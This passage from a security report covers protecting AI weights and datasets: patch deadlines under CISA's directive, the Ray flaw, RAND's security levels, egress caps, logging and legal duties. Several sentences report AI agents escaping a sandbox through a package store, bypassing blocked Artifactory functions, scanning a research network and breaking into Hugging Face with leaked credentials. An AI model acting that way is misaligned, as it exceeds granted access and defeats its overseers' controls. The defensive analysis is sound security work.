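| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 3 days | 14 days |
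| Yes | No | Total | 3 days and forensic check | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 3 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 60 days |
| No | No | Total | 14 days | Next upgrade |
| No | No | Partial | 60 days | Next upgrade |

"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. The forensic check is a quick search of the machine for signs that someone has already broken in.

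The directive binds civilian executive branch agencies but exempts national security systems and certain military and intelligence systems. It replaces BOD 19-02, which covered systems reachable from the internet, and BOD 22-01, which set up the KEV catalog. Under BOD 22-01, agencies had to report their progress but faced no penalty for missing deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

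Private AI companies don't have to follow the directive, though CISA encourages them to adopt similar rules. Some may have to follow related rules because they do business with the government. FedRAMP (2026), which certifies cloud services for US agencies, will require certified providers to follow its matching rules from December 7, 2026. Agencies must start meeting CISA's deadlines by the same date. FedRAMP calls its older monthly scanning process insufficient.

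The law firm Wiley Rein calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). That seems fair for a large organization, since Verizon found that a full fix takes a median of 43 days. The criticism is less convincing for the few machines in an AI company that can read private weights.

The answers may also be hard to get. According to the directive, CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every CVE. But Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* puts the coverage for automation and control at only 45.8 percent. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells ratings that fill the gap, so it has a reason to stress the problem. FedRAMP's rules include a simple solution, which is that providers must assume attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence that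 they can't.

The larger weakness for AI systems is that none of the four questions is about what the machine holds. A research server with an unreleased model gets the same deadline as an empty test server. An AI company that uses the table could add a fifth question, whether the machine can read private weights or datasets, and shorten the deadline if it can. It should also replace "next upgrade" with a date, because research code without a maintainer may never be upgraded again, leaving the flaw in place.

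### Which deadline applied to the Ray flaw

The dates show how late the KEV listing came:

| Date | Event | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| November 24, 2025 | First recorded attempts to exploit the flaw | −2 |
| November 26, 2025 | Publication | 0 |
| November 28, 2025 | CISA rates automation and control | 2 |
| March 11, 2026 | VulnCheck lists the flaw as exploited | 105 |
| August 17, 2026 | CISA adds it to the KEV catalog | 264 |
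| August 20, 2026 | CISA's deadline | 267 |

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025) gives the March date, and Intruder's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025), which reproduces CISA's catalog entry, gives the August dates. An organization that waited for the listing before patching would have run the flawed version for almost nine months after a fix became available.

In November, CISA rated the flaw as not automatable and as giving total control. The "not automatable" rating makes sense because the browser attack depends on someone opening a web page. Under those ratings, once CISA had listed the flaw, organizations had to patch publicly exposed machines within three days and run a forensic check on them, and patch any other machines within 14 days. The August 20 date therefore matches the deadline for exposed machines. The catalog entry mentions forensic checks and leaves each organization to determine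 which of its machines are exposed. Organizations would have had until August 31 to patch the others, unless CISA had changed its automation rating by then.

Tenable, by contrast, says the directive allows three days to fix any KEV flaw that gives an attacker total control, whether or not the machine is publicly exposed. CERT/CC's table contradicts this for flaws that attackers can't automate. CISA's own summary, which GajShield reproduces from an August 19 alert about an MLflow flaw, also singles out publicly exposed machines. CERT/CC is probably right, though a company with model weights on the machine loses little by choosing the shorter deadline.

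It is harder to determine whether a developer's laptop counts as exposed. CERT/CC defines exposure as being accessible to untrusted parties over a public network. A laptop whose copy of Ray accepts only local connections would not normally meet that definition, but the flaw lets any website the developer visits send jobs to Ray. The laptop probably does count as exposed under FedRAMP's test, which is whether the *flaw* is reachable over the internet.

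The difference would have been much greater before the listing. If the directive had existed in November 2025, an exposed Ray server would have had to be patched within 14 days, while an unexposed laptop could have waited for its next upgrade. The table would therefore have allowed the longest delay for developers' machines, which the advisory describes as the main target.

Other scores wouldn't have corrected this reliably. Intruder lists the flaw as critical (9.4) under version 4.0 of the CVSS severity scale but below critical (8.8) under version 3.1. Exploit Intel also shows a score of 0.0001 from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which means an estimated one in 10,000 chance of exploitation over the next 30 days. But the same page says attackers had already exploited the flaw.

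### Whether the recorded attacks could have worked

The attempts of November 24 came from RondoDox, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines) that tried 174 different vulnerabilities on decoys between May 2025 and February 2026. Godinho explains in *RondoDox Botnet* that code demonstrating the Ray flaw was available before the CVE record, and the botnet's operators evidently noticed. But they mistakenly sent requests with a label that began with "Mozilla", which Ray's old check rejected, so the attempts would have failed even on an unpatched server.

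The mistake would be easy to correct, but the corrected request wouldn't need this flaw, because RondoDox contacts servers directly and not through someone's browser. On a Ray server that is open to the internet, a direct request with a different label exploits an older flaw, the missing login behind the ShadowRay attacks. As VulnCheck warns, Ray 2.52.0 doesn't stop such requests unless the operator turns on the new login.

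CISA can add a vulnerability to KEV after only failed attempts to exploit it, and Blake (2026) notes in *Ray CVE-2025-62593* that CISA hasn't described the attacks or named any victims. The listing therefore doesn't establish that anyone lost data through the browser attack. It is still a good reason to patch, because a demonstration of the full attack is public and one visit to a web page may be enough for it to succeed.

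### Testing and installing the fix

Security fixes often arrive together with other changes. The earliest fixed version listed in Ray's advisory is 2.52.0, so a team on 2.40.0 has to accept the changes from twelve releases to fix one flaw. Some of those changes may break the team's code or slow its jobs.

GPU software components are especially dependent on one another's versions. Each PyTorch build targets a particular version of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on GPUs, and that version needs a sufficiently recent driver. An old driver can therefore prevent a team from installing a patched framework. Containers use the host machine's driver, so updating it affects every team on that machine and requires stopping all their GPU programs.

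A useful test of an update repeats the system's normal work. For an inference server, the team can install the update on one machine, send it a small share of requests, and compare its answers and speed with the old version's. For a training run, engineers can load a recent checkpoint on a few spare machines with the update installed, train for some steps, and check that the error falls as it did before. The test machines then hold another copy of the weights, so they need the same protection as the original machines, and the team has to delete the copy afterwards.

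Teams may be reluctant to stop a long training run, but the lost time is often small. If the Korean cluster's operators had stopped just after a checkpoint, spent four hours on updates and then taken the usual half hour to reload, they would have lost about 4.5 hours of a 55-day period:

4.5 / (55 × 24) = 0.34 percent

An update that subtly changes a job's calculations could do far more harm than the pause to install it if nobody noticed for a week, so testing the update matters more than keeping the pause short. Updating machines one by one doesn't avoid the pause, because machines in the same job usually need matching versions. A team can shorten the pause by preparing updated spare machines in advance and moving the job to them at the next checkpoint.

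Many fixes don't require pausing training. A team can usually update a gateway, an experiment tracker or a researcher's laptop while the training job continues elsewhere. A policy of changing nothing during a run would needlessly leave these systems exposed.

When code has no maintainer, the team has to decide whether to keep it. If the team still uses the code, someone can move it to supported packages or apply just the security fix to the old package. Fixing the old package is quicker, but the same person then has to follow every later advisory for it. If nobody uses the code, deleting its environment removes the flaw without any testing.

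### Checking the fix and looking for intruders

A machine can keep running old code after an update is installed. A Python program that started before the update keeps using the old package until it restarts, and a notebook can stay open for months. Teams should check the version inside the running process, then search again for old images that someone could use to start new containers. One clean scan isn't enough, because Equifax's scan missed the portal that attackers were already testing.

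For Ray, the check also has to cover the settings, because a version scan would pass Ray 2.52.0 even if token authentication was off. A team can test this by sending a harmless request without a token from an ordinary office machine and confirming that the cluster rejects it.

Teams should start checking for earlier intrusion before the repair, because the repair can destroy evidence. Rebuilding a container deletes the files inside the old one, and restarting a Ray cluster can erase its job history. Teams can save the disk, logs and job history first, provided this doesn't leave an attacker connected.

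GajShield, a security vendor, recommends searching logs back to at least November 2025 for unexplained Ray jobs, shell commands, new accounts, cryptocurrency miners and unusual connections. Intrusions are hard to spot because researchers routinely use Ray to run arbitrary commands across many machines. A list of who normally submits jobs, and from where, makes unusual jobs easier to recognize. If the search finds an intrusion, or the logs don't go back far enough to rule one out, the team should also replace every access key that was accessible from the machine.

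### When there is no patch or the run cannot stop

CISA's directive offers little help with flaws that have no patch. Wiley Rein points out that the guidance doesn't address them and treats the available patch as the default remedy. In its catalog entry for Ray, CISA tells users to stop using the product if no mitigation is available. If Ray is being used for a training run, that would mean stopping the run.

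Isolation is usually the quickest substitute for patching. Operators can disconnect a server from the internet, or accept connections only from the few machines that need it. This lengthens the deadline in six of the eight rows of CISA's table. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that taking a machine off public exposure can move 76.7 percent of its CVEs to longer deadlines. The share should be higher under CERT/CC's table, where isolation extends the deadline for every flaw outside the KEV catalog. Tenable may be counting only the flaws that can then wait for the next upgrade.

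FedRAMP lets cloud providers isolate a flaw instead of removing it completely, as long as attackers can no longer reach it over the internet or automate attacks on it. This is practical for a service that can't stop, but it depends on getting the isolation right. Attackers could reach the Ray flaw on a private network through a browser, so isolating a vulnerable cluster would also have meant blocking access from every computer used to browse the web. GajShield suggests separate administrative workstations for this. Limits on outgoing traffic can also make it harder to remove stolen files.

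Disabling the vulnerable function interrupts less work. For example, an operator waiting to update LiteLLM could block requests to the function that tests new tool connections, and customers could still use the models. However, the operator has to know exactly which requests trigger the flaw. Blocking them also does not protect against other flaws, as OpenAI found when its agents used a different flaw to get around the blocked functions in Artifactory.

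Moving the weights works well when the machine isn't using them. In the hypothetical case from the first section, a laboratory patched its public servers after 26 days but left a research machine unpatched for 79. If the laboratory had deleted the weights from the research machine on day 26 and revoked the machine's access to storage, the flaw would have stopped exposing the weights that day. The machine would still have been vulnerable, but an intruder would have found much less on it. An inference server or a training job needs its weights in memory, so a team has to isolate the machine or pause the work instead.

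### Fast updates and bad updates

A new release can cause harm. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A malicious release is worse for an AI company, because it can steal the keys to stored weights from a machine that had no exploitable flaw before the update.

Pinned versions protect against malicious new releases but preserve old flaws, and delaying each installation has the same drawback. The cases described earlier show roughly how long a useful delay might be. The malicious LiteLLM releases stayed online for less than two hours each time, while the first recorded attacks on LMDeploy and marimo came more than nine hours after disclosure. A company that waited four hours would have avoided the malicious releases and still had more than five hours to patch the other two programs. Waiting a full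 day would have been too long for those two, at least on servers open to the internet.

These four cases suggest treating routine and urgent updates differently, though they are too few to establish a reliable rule, and the next malicious release may go unnoticed for longer. Routine releases can wait a week while other people and automated scanners examine them. A release that fixes a serious flaw on an exposed machine should be installed the same day, after someone has confirmed that the project's advisory names that exact version. This check would catch a malicious release that simply appears as the newest version, but an attacker who controls the project's accounts could defeat it by publishing a false advisory.

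If operators close an exposed gateway to outsiders as soon as they learn of a flaw, they can spend a day testing the update without leaving the gateway open to attack. Customers lose service during that time, so this approach suits research tools and internal servers better than a public product. For a public product, the team can keep a tested copy of the previous version in case the update fails, although going back to it also brings back the flaw.

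## Access control and monitoring around weights and data

Even a company that patches quickly runs some vulnerable software, because attackers find zero-days and some known flaws have no fix. What an intruder gains by exploiting a flaw depends on what the compromised machine can read and how much it can send out before someone reacts. RAND's 2024 study addresses both factors with five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a more capable class of attacker than the last.

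### Fewer copies and separate networks

Every machine that holds the weights might have an unpatched flaw that an intruder could use. If each machine has a 2 percent chance per month of exposing its copy, and the chances are independent, a laboratory with copies on 40 machines has a 55 percent chance of at least one exposure in a month (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). With four machines, the chance is 8 percent. The real difference between 40 machines and four is probably smaller, because machines that run the same software share its flaws.

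At SL2, RAND allows weights only on servers, not laptops, and expects the company to block unapproved copies or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the weights are kept in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make another copy on their own. A list of copies would also speed up the response to an attack, since OpenAI took several extra days to find every running copy of its research models in July 2026. Deleting old checkpoints helps less if the newest one stays on the same file system, because an intruder who can read it will take the newest.

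If the weights are on a separate network, an intruder on an office laptop has to get through one of a few connections to reach them. The company can inspect traffic at those connections and patch the software that runs them first. But one weak connection can break the isolation. OpenAI's agents, for example, escaped their sandbox through the package store that linked it to the internet.

### Expiring credentials and second approvals

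A key that expires after an hour is useless to someone who finds it in a log a week later. Equifax's attackers relied on a file of stored passwords, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face used credentials they found in a public dataset. Short-lived credentials would have been less useful to the attackers in both cases.

Short-lived access keys help much less while an intruder still controls a machine, because the machine can request a new key whenever the old one expires. A key that lasts an hour also gives the intruder enough time to copy 450 GB at one gigabit per second. Keys therefore also need narrow permissions, so that a program that only writes training logs can't use its key to download a checkpoint.

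Two-person approval is meant to stop one dishonest employee or one stolen account from releasing the weights. At SL3, RAND requires two people to approve changes to sensitive code, and several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy of the weights. These approvals fail if an intruder controls several accounts, as in the October attack on LiteLLM. RAND's SL4 adds a delay, for example 24 hours between proposing a change and approving it, so others have time to notice.

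Approval rules also do nothing about a flaw in the storage software itself. An exploit that reads the files directly never asks for approval.

### Using weights without reading them

Most people who work with a model don't need its weight files. RAND's SL3 benchmark therefore allows authorized users to work with weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult.

- A narrow service accepts text and returns the model's answers. Researchers who fine-tune the model get two more functions, one that runs inputs through it and one that sends corrections back through it, but neither returns the weights.
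- A secure environment lets researchers run any code they like on the weights but limits how much can come out, for example to less than 1 percent of the weights' size per year.
- An isolated room gives free access to the weights on computers with no outside connections, and guards keep storage devices from entering or leaving.

In one incident, a service that returned only a model's answers limited the damage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, which lets a program send requests to a model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, and got answers but no weights. The misuse was still serious because Mythos Preview ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological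 requests.

RAND suggests that each researcher using the secure environment could have a monthly output quota of 1 GB, with perhaps 50 such accounts. In a year, one researcher could then remove 12 GB, but an intruder who took over all 50 accounts could remove 600 GB. That is 60 percent of a 1 TB model's weights, far above RAND's example of 1 percent. A company that adopts quotas would also need to limit the total across all accounts.

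None of these interfaces protects the weights from a flaw in the interface's software. An inference server holds the whole model in memory, so an intruder who can run code there can bypass the restriction that only the model's answers leave the server. RAND therefore recommends that the code that touches weights be small and use as few outside libraries as possible. At SL4, requests must pass through specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary programs.

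### Encryption at rest and during computation

Encryption at rest protects files from someone who steals a backup or gets into storage without the key. It offers little protection if an intruder exploits a flaw in a model loader or inference server to take over a program that is allowed to decrypt the files. RAND's SL2 therefore requires a separate key management system, with authentication before each use of a key.

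Confidential computing extends the protection to weights in use. A processor sets aside a protected area that the rest of the machine, including the operating system, can't read. In RAND's version, the decryption key never leaves that area, and only code that auditors have checked and signed can run there. That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer. A flaw in the operating system, a container tool or another customer's program would no longer expose the weights, though a flaw in the approved code still could.

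Many of the experts RAND consulted independently described confidential computing as a strategic next step for protecting weights, and others agreed. In mid-2024 it wasn't ready for large-scale use on GPUs, and the GPU versions available then didn't protect against physical tampering. Nevo and colleagues still included it among their urgent priorities, but noted that it would be harder than the others, most of which they thought companies could achieve within about a year.

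### How long a cap on outgoing data delays a theft

Weights are large, so a limit on outgoing traffic can slow a thief who has already taken over the servers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made an early case for this, arguing that such limits are relatively simple to enforce. The time to copy a file is its size divided by the rate:

1 TB at 1 gigabit per second: 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

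At 10 megabits per second, the same file takes about 9.3 days. The table below also includes the model compressed to a quarter of its size and a dataset as large as the 150 GB one described earlier.

| Limit | 1 TB of weights | 250 GB version | 150 GB dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 5.6 hours | 3.3 hours |
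| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 2.3 days | 1.4 days |
| 50 GB per year | 20 years | 5 years | 3 years |

A cap only buys time, and the time is worth nothing unless someone notices. In 43 days, the median time organizations took to fully fix a known exploited flaw, a connection limited to 10 megabits per second can still carry 4.6 TB. A company can work backwards from its own speed:

highest safe rate = size of the smallest useful copy ÷ time to notice and stop the theft

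If only a complete 1 TB copy is useful to a thief, a company that would stop the thief within three days needs to limit outbound transfers to about 31 megabits per second. If the company needed 76 days, as long as Equifax's attackers were active, the limit would be 1.2 megabits per second.

A limit based on a model's current file size could be much too generous, because the smallest useful copy may be much smaller. Versions with four bits per weight still perform decently, and in some designs a quarter of the weights might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises setting limits as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is, which would cut both of these limits to a tenth. Compression that preserves the weights exactly has a modest effect, with Cloudflare reporting savings of 15 to 22 percent for its own method, *Unweight*. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*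 (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that a thief willing to repair the model afterwards could compress it far more, though the tests were on small open models and the results for large ones were extrapolated.

Small files are the worst case because an attacker can copy them out quickly. For example, a company may fine-tune a public model and store its changes in a separate file called a LoRA adapter. Only the adapter is private, and a 100 MB adapter would take 80 seconds to transfer over a 10-megabit-per-second connection.

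### Making room for customers

A cap on outbound data can't be lower than the traffic customers need. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues guess in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that OpenAI produces about 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. If so, a cap just large enough for customers would delay a thief by only about a day. Both figures are rough, but a commenter on the post suggested 1 to 10 TB for both the model and the daily output of one data center, which gives a similar ratio and so a similar delay.

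A thief who used the entire data cap would leave no room for customers' answers, and a commenter pointed out that somebody would surely notice if every request failed for 24 hours. To avoid notice, a thief could use only the gap between the cap and normal traffic. If the cap is 1.2 TB a day and customers use 1 TB, copying a 1 TB model takes five days. But traffic varies during the day, so a cap high enough for the busiest hour leaves a lot of unused capacity at night.

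Rinberg and colleagues suggest compressing customers' text before it passes through the cap. They used a language model to compress real chatbot conversations to 18 percent of their size, or to 9 percent with adapters trained on particular subjects. By their estimate, this would extend the one-day delay to five or ten days. Having the model rewrite its answers more briefly could double the delay, at least for math and programming questions. In a more extreme method, a small model outside the cap asks a large one yes/no questions, and each answer uses one bit. This could extend the delay to 250 days if it worked every time, but on harder tests it solved only 7 to 38 percent of the problems the small model had got wrong.

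These experiments support the claim that text compresses well, but they don't test whether a cap stops a real intruder. The compression software would also run alongside the weights and need patching.

RAND's SL4 benchmark goes much further and suggests limiting all outgoing data to, for example, 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model this is 50 GB, the last row of the table. A service that sends out 1 TB a day would send 7,300 times that limit in a year. Even if the company split the service among 100 separate installations with a 50 GB allowance each, every one would send 73 times its limit. RAND says the threshold needs more research, and its experts argued heatedly over whether such caps are extremely useful and compatible with normal work or ineffective and very harmful to it. The arithmetic supports the critics for a popular public service, but not for a research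 cluster that mostly needs to send out charts and test results.

### Logs and alarms

An intruder with administrator rights can usually delete the logs on that machine, as the attacker did on LiteLLM's release system. A company can prevent this by immediately sending each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes. RAND requires this kind of log at SL2. At SL4, a one-way hardware link carries the entries, so nobody on the sending side can reach the stored entries. The intruder can still stop new entries from being sent, but a sudden gap in the log is a reason to investigate. The logs should also include how much data was sent out over each connection.

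Logs are useful only if somebody acts on them. In the contractor incident, according to The Next Web, the path to Anthropic's models stayed open for several weeks until an outsider reported it. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the path the same day, so nearly all of the exposure came from not noticing it sooner. In June 2026, OpenAI's monitoring did detect agents scanning the research network, but on-call staff let the test continue. Alarms should therefore go to someone with the authority to stop a test or a training run.

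Monitoring is easiest where normal behavior is simple. A new kind of connection stands out on a machine that only loads weights and returns text, but it is harder to spot on a research machine, whose activity changes every day. Restricted interfaces therefore also make monitoring easier, because they limit the range of normal behavior. Some companies also plant decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights that raises an alarm when someone opens it. RAND includes decoys at SL3 but notes that many experts consider them ineffective.

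### Datasets that many people have to read

A company has to show training examples to the people who label and check them, but it can control how much each person sees. Suppose a labeler views 500 examples a day at 2 KB each, or 1 MB. One labeler would need 150,000 days to see all of a 150 GB dataset, and 1,000 labelers working together would need 150. The company can protect most of the dataset by showing examples one at a time on a web page that counts views, rather than giving labelers a shared folder that exposes all the files.

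Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle for protecting know-how. It means dividing information so that few people have all of it, and it suits datasets too. For example, the people who check medical answers don't need the programming examples. Only the training job needs all the data, which it can read through an account that no person uses.

The table shows how each measure carries over to datasets and what kind of evidence supports it.

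| Measure | Usefulness for datasets | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer copies | High, but training machines may need local copies | Inferred from incidents, including OpenAI's search for copies |
| Separate networks | High for storage, lower where outside labelers work | Inferred from incidents, which also show that connections fail |
| Short-lived credentials | High | Inferred from incidents with stolen passwords and keys |
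| Restricted interfaces | Partial: they limit volume, not reading | Expert advice and the contractor incident |
| Two-person approval | High for bulk exports, impractical for daily reading | Expert advice; the LiteLLM attack shows a weakness |
| Encryption at rest | High for backups and lost disks | Expert advice |
| Confidential computing | Partial: it can protect training but not labeling | Expert advice, with strong agreement |
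| Egress caps | Low, since datasets can be small | Calculations and tests of compression; experts disagree |
| Logs an intruder can't alter | High | Inferred from incidents with deleted or missing records |

Nobody has published a controlled comparison in which similar companies with and without one of these measures faced the same attackers. Such a trial is probably impossible, but companies can test their own defenses. At SL4, RAND recommends installing software beside the weights to continually try to send data to the internet, and having a team try to get information out by any route it can find. Published results from such tests would be better evidence than anything in the table.

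### The SL1 to SL5 benchmarks

RAND's benchmarks are cumulative, so each level also includes the measures below it. The table gives the main requirements for updates, access and monitoring.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Updates | Access to weights | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Two weeks on company devices, a month in difficult cases | Relevant groups of employees, with multifactor login | A log of which account opened the weights and when |
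| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate efforts | 7 days on personal devices, 21 on production systems | The full development team, with hardware security keys | Uneditable logs and searches for stray copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | For critical fixes, 2 days on personal devices and 7 on production systems | At most 100 people with output-limited access, 50 with direct access in an isolated network and 20 who can make copies | Sampled reviews by people and automatic detection of unusual activity |
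| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | No shorter deadline, but only approved software may run | Specialized hardware, confidential computing and a physical cap on output | Alerts for anything outside a few known kinds of behavior |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Software only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source | An isolated network, or special devices that never release weights; nobody works alone | Frequent inspections of the equipment for tampering |

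At SL2 and SL3, a device that misses its patching deadline loses access, so a late patch causes a problem for the device's owner instead of putting the weights at risk.

Even SL3's seven-day deadline for production systems would have been too slow for the LMDeploy flaw, which attackers tried to exploit within 13 hours of the main advisory. CISA's 2026 directive allows only three days for the most urgent flaws. The RAND deadlines date from 2024, and a company that uses them now should probably shorten them for exposed machines. Above SL3, the benchmarks rely less on speed. They assume that attackers have several zero-days, so they require four independent layers of defense at SL4 and eight at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others fail.

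The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed over the details of SL3. On the higher levels, opinions ranged from thinking SL3 would already stop everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, partly because the special devices it requires didn't exist. It presents the benchmarks as rough guidance rather than a standard, so a company that meets most of a level's requirements can't claim to be safe from that level's attackers. An attacker could bypass the company's other protections by stealing a forgotten copy of the weights from an old server.

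### What the restrictions cost researchers

Many common tools for debugging models and studying how they work need direct access to the weights, and RAND acknowledges that such tools don't meet its SL3 rules. The output quota could also restrict this work. Suppose a researcher wants to save the internal values of a model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. That is 2 MB per token, so a monthly quota of 1 GB would cover 500 tokens, or less than a page of text. The researcher would have to do the analysis inside the secure environment and take out only the results. This is workable for a planned experiment but tiresome for open-ended exploration, where researchers often don't know in advance what to look at.

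The experts disagreed most sharply about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless that number is cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Better interfaces reduce this conflict because researchers who can run experiments without reading the weight files don't need direct access to them.

SL4 is much more demanding. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail the SL4 security review because they have so many dependencies, so a company would have to secure them at great effort or build its own. The security team would need about 100 people and could block product decisions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect an even sharper conflict for know-how at the top levels, since protecting ideas means restricting conversations and travel. Datasets probably fall between weights and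 know-how.

Fewer copies of weights and data, expiring keys and uneditable logs interfere relatively little with research. These measures take engineering work to set up, but most people would hardly notice them afterward. A company that needs to avoid disrupting its research could start with them.

### What developers say about their protections

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had activated its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop sophisticated non-state attackers. It described more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to authorize access to weights and restricting employees' devices to approved programs. It also introduced preliminary limits on outgoing traffic. In the long term, it aims to set the limit so low that even a thief with extensive control of its systems would find it very difficult to remove the weights before being detected. Anthropic says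 this work also forced it to learn how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect attacks. It doesn't disclose the limit or its patching times, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

Anthropic's later policy is less binding. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since February 2026, introduced public roadmaps with goals for security and other areas. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments" but promises to grade its own progress openly. The roadmap's security aim is to prevent the theft, sabotage and manipulation of models.

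The outside checks on record mostly concern other risks. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might cause harm. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's evidence and reasoning, which is different from testing the security around the weights. Since April 2026, a trust that oversees Anthropic has also been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports (Anthropic).

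According to the security blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says that after-the-fact monitoring doesn't yet cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Few companies publish such useful admissions. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that weights on rented machines are at most as secure as the company that owns the machines, and concludes that Anthropic probably couldn't withstand a corporate espionage team at one of its cloud providers. The general point is right unless confidential computing keeps the provider out. The conclusion about Anthropic is harder to assess because it depends on private arrangements with those providers.

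OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) includes regular third-party audits among the security controls for its more capable models and allows for public summaries of the results. OpenAI's account of the July 2026 incidents is more concrete, since it describes real failures and how staff moved checkpoints into restricted storage. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses RAND's scale to recommend protection around SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for one that could greatly speed up AI research. Neither framework gives patching times. A company could publish its median time to patch the machines that hold weights, which would not help an attacker much and would let outsiders compare it with Verizon's figure of 43 days.

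### Legal duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect those models and their physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers they intend to stop, and these must include at least insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also keep a register of where unreleased weights are stored, encrypt those weights, restrict access to them and harden the interfaces. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same aims. The Act's duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

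California's SB 53, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer. Developers choose the measures themselves but can face a fine of up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow their framework.

The rules on reporting thefts differ more. Under the EU code, a company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights. SB 53 counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury, so if a rival quietly copied a developer's model, the developer might have nothing to report under that heading. Anthropic (2026) proposed rules in June under which unauthorized exfiltration would count by itself. Such a rule would gradually show whether the lack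 of publicly known thefts is due to good security or to developers not disclosing them, at least for thefts that developers notice.

Neither the EU code nor SB 53 specifies how many days developers have to install patches, and the detailed protections in both are for model weights. A developer could comply with those provisions and still keep a curated training dataset in a folder that every contractor can copy.
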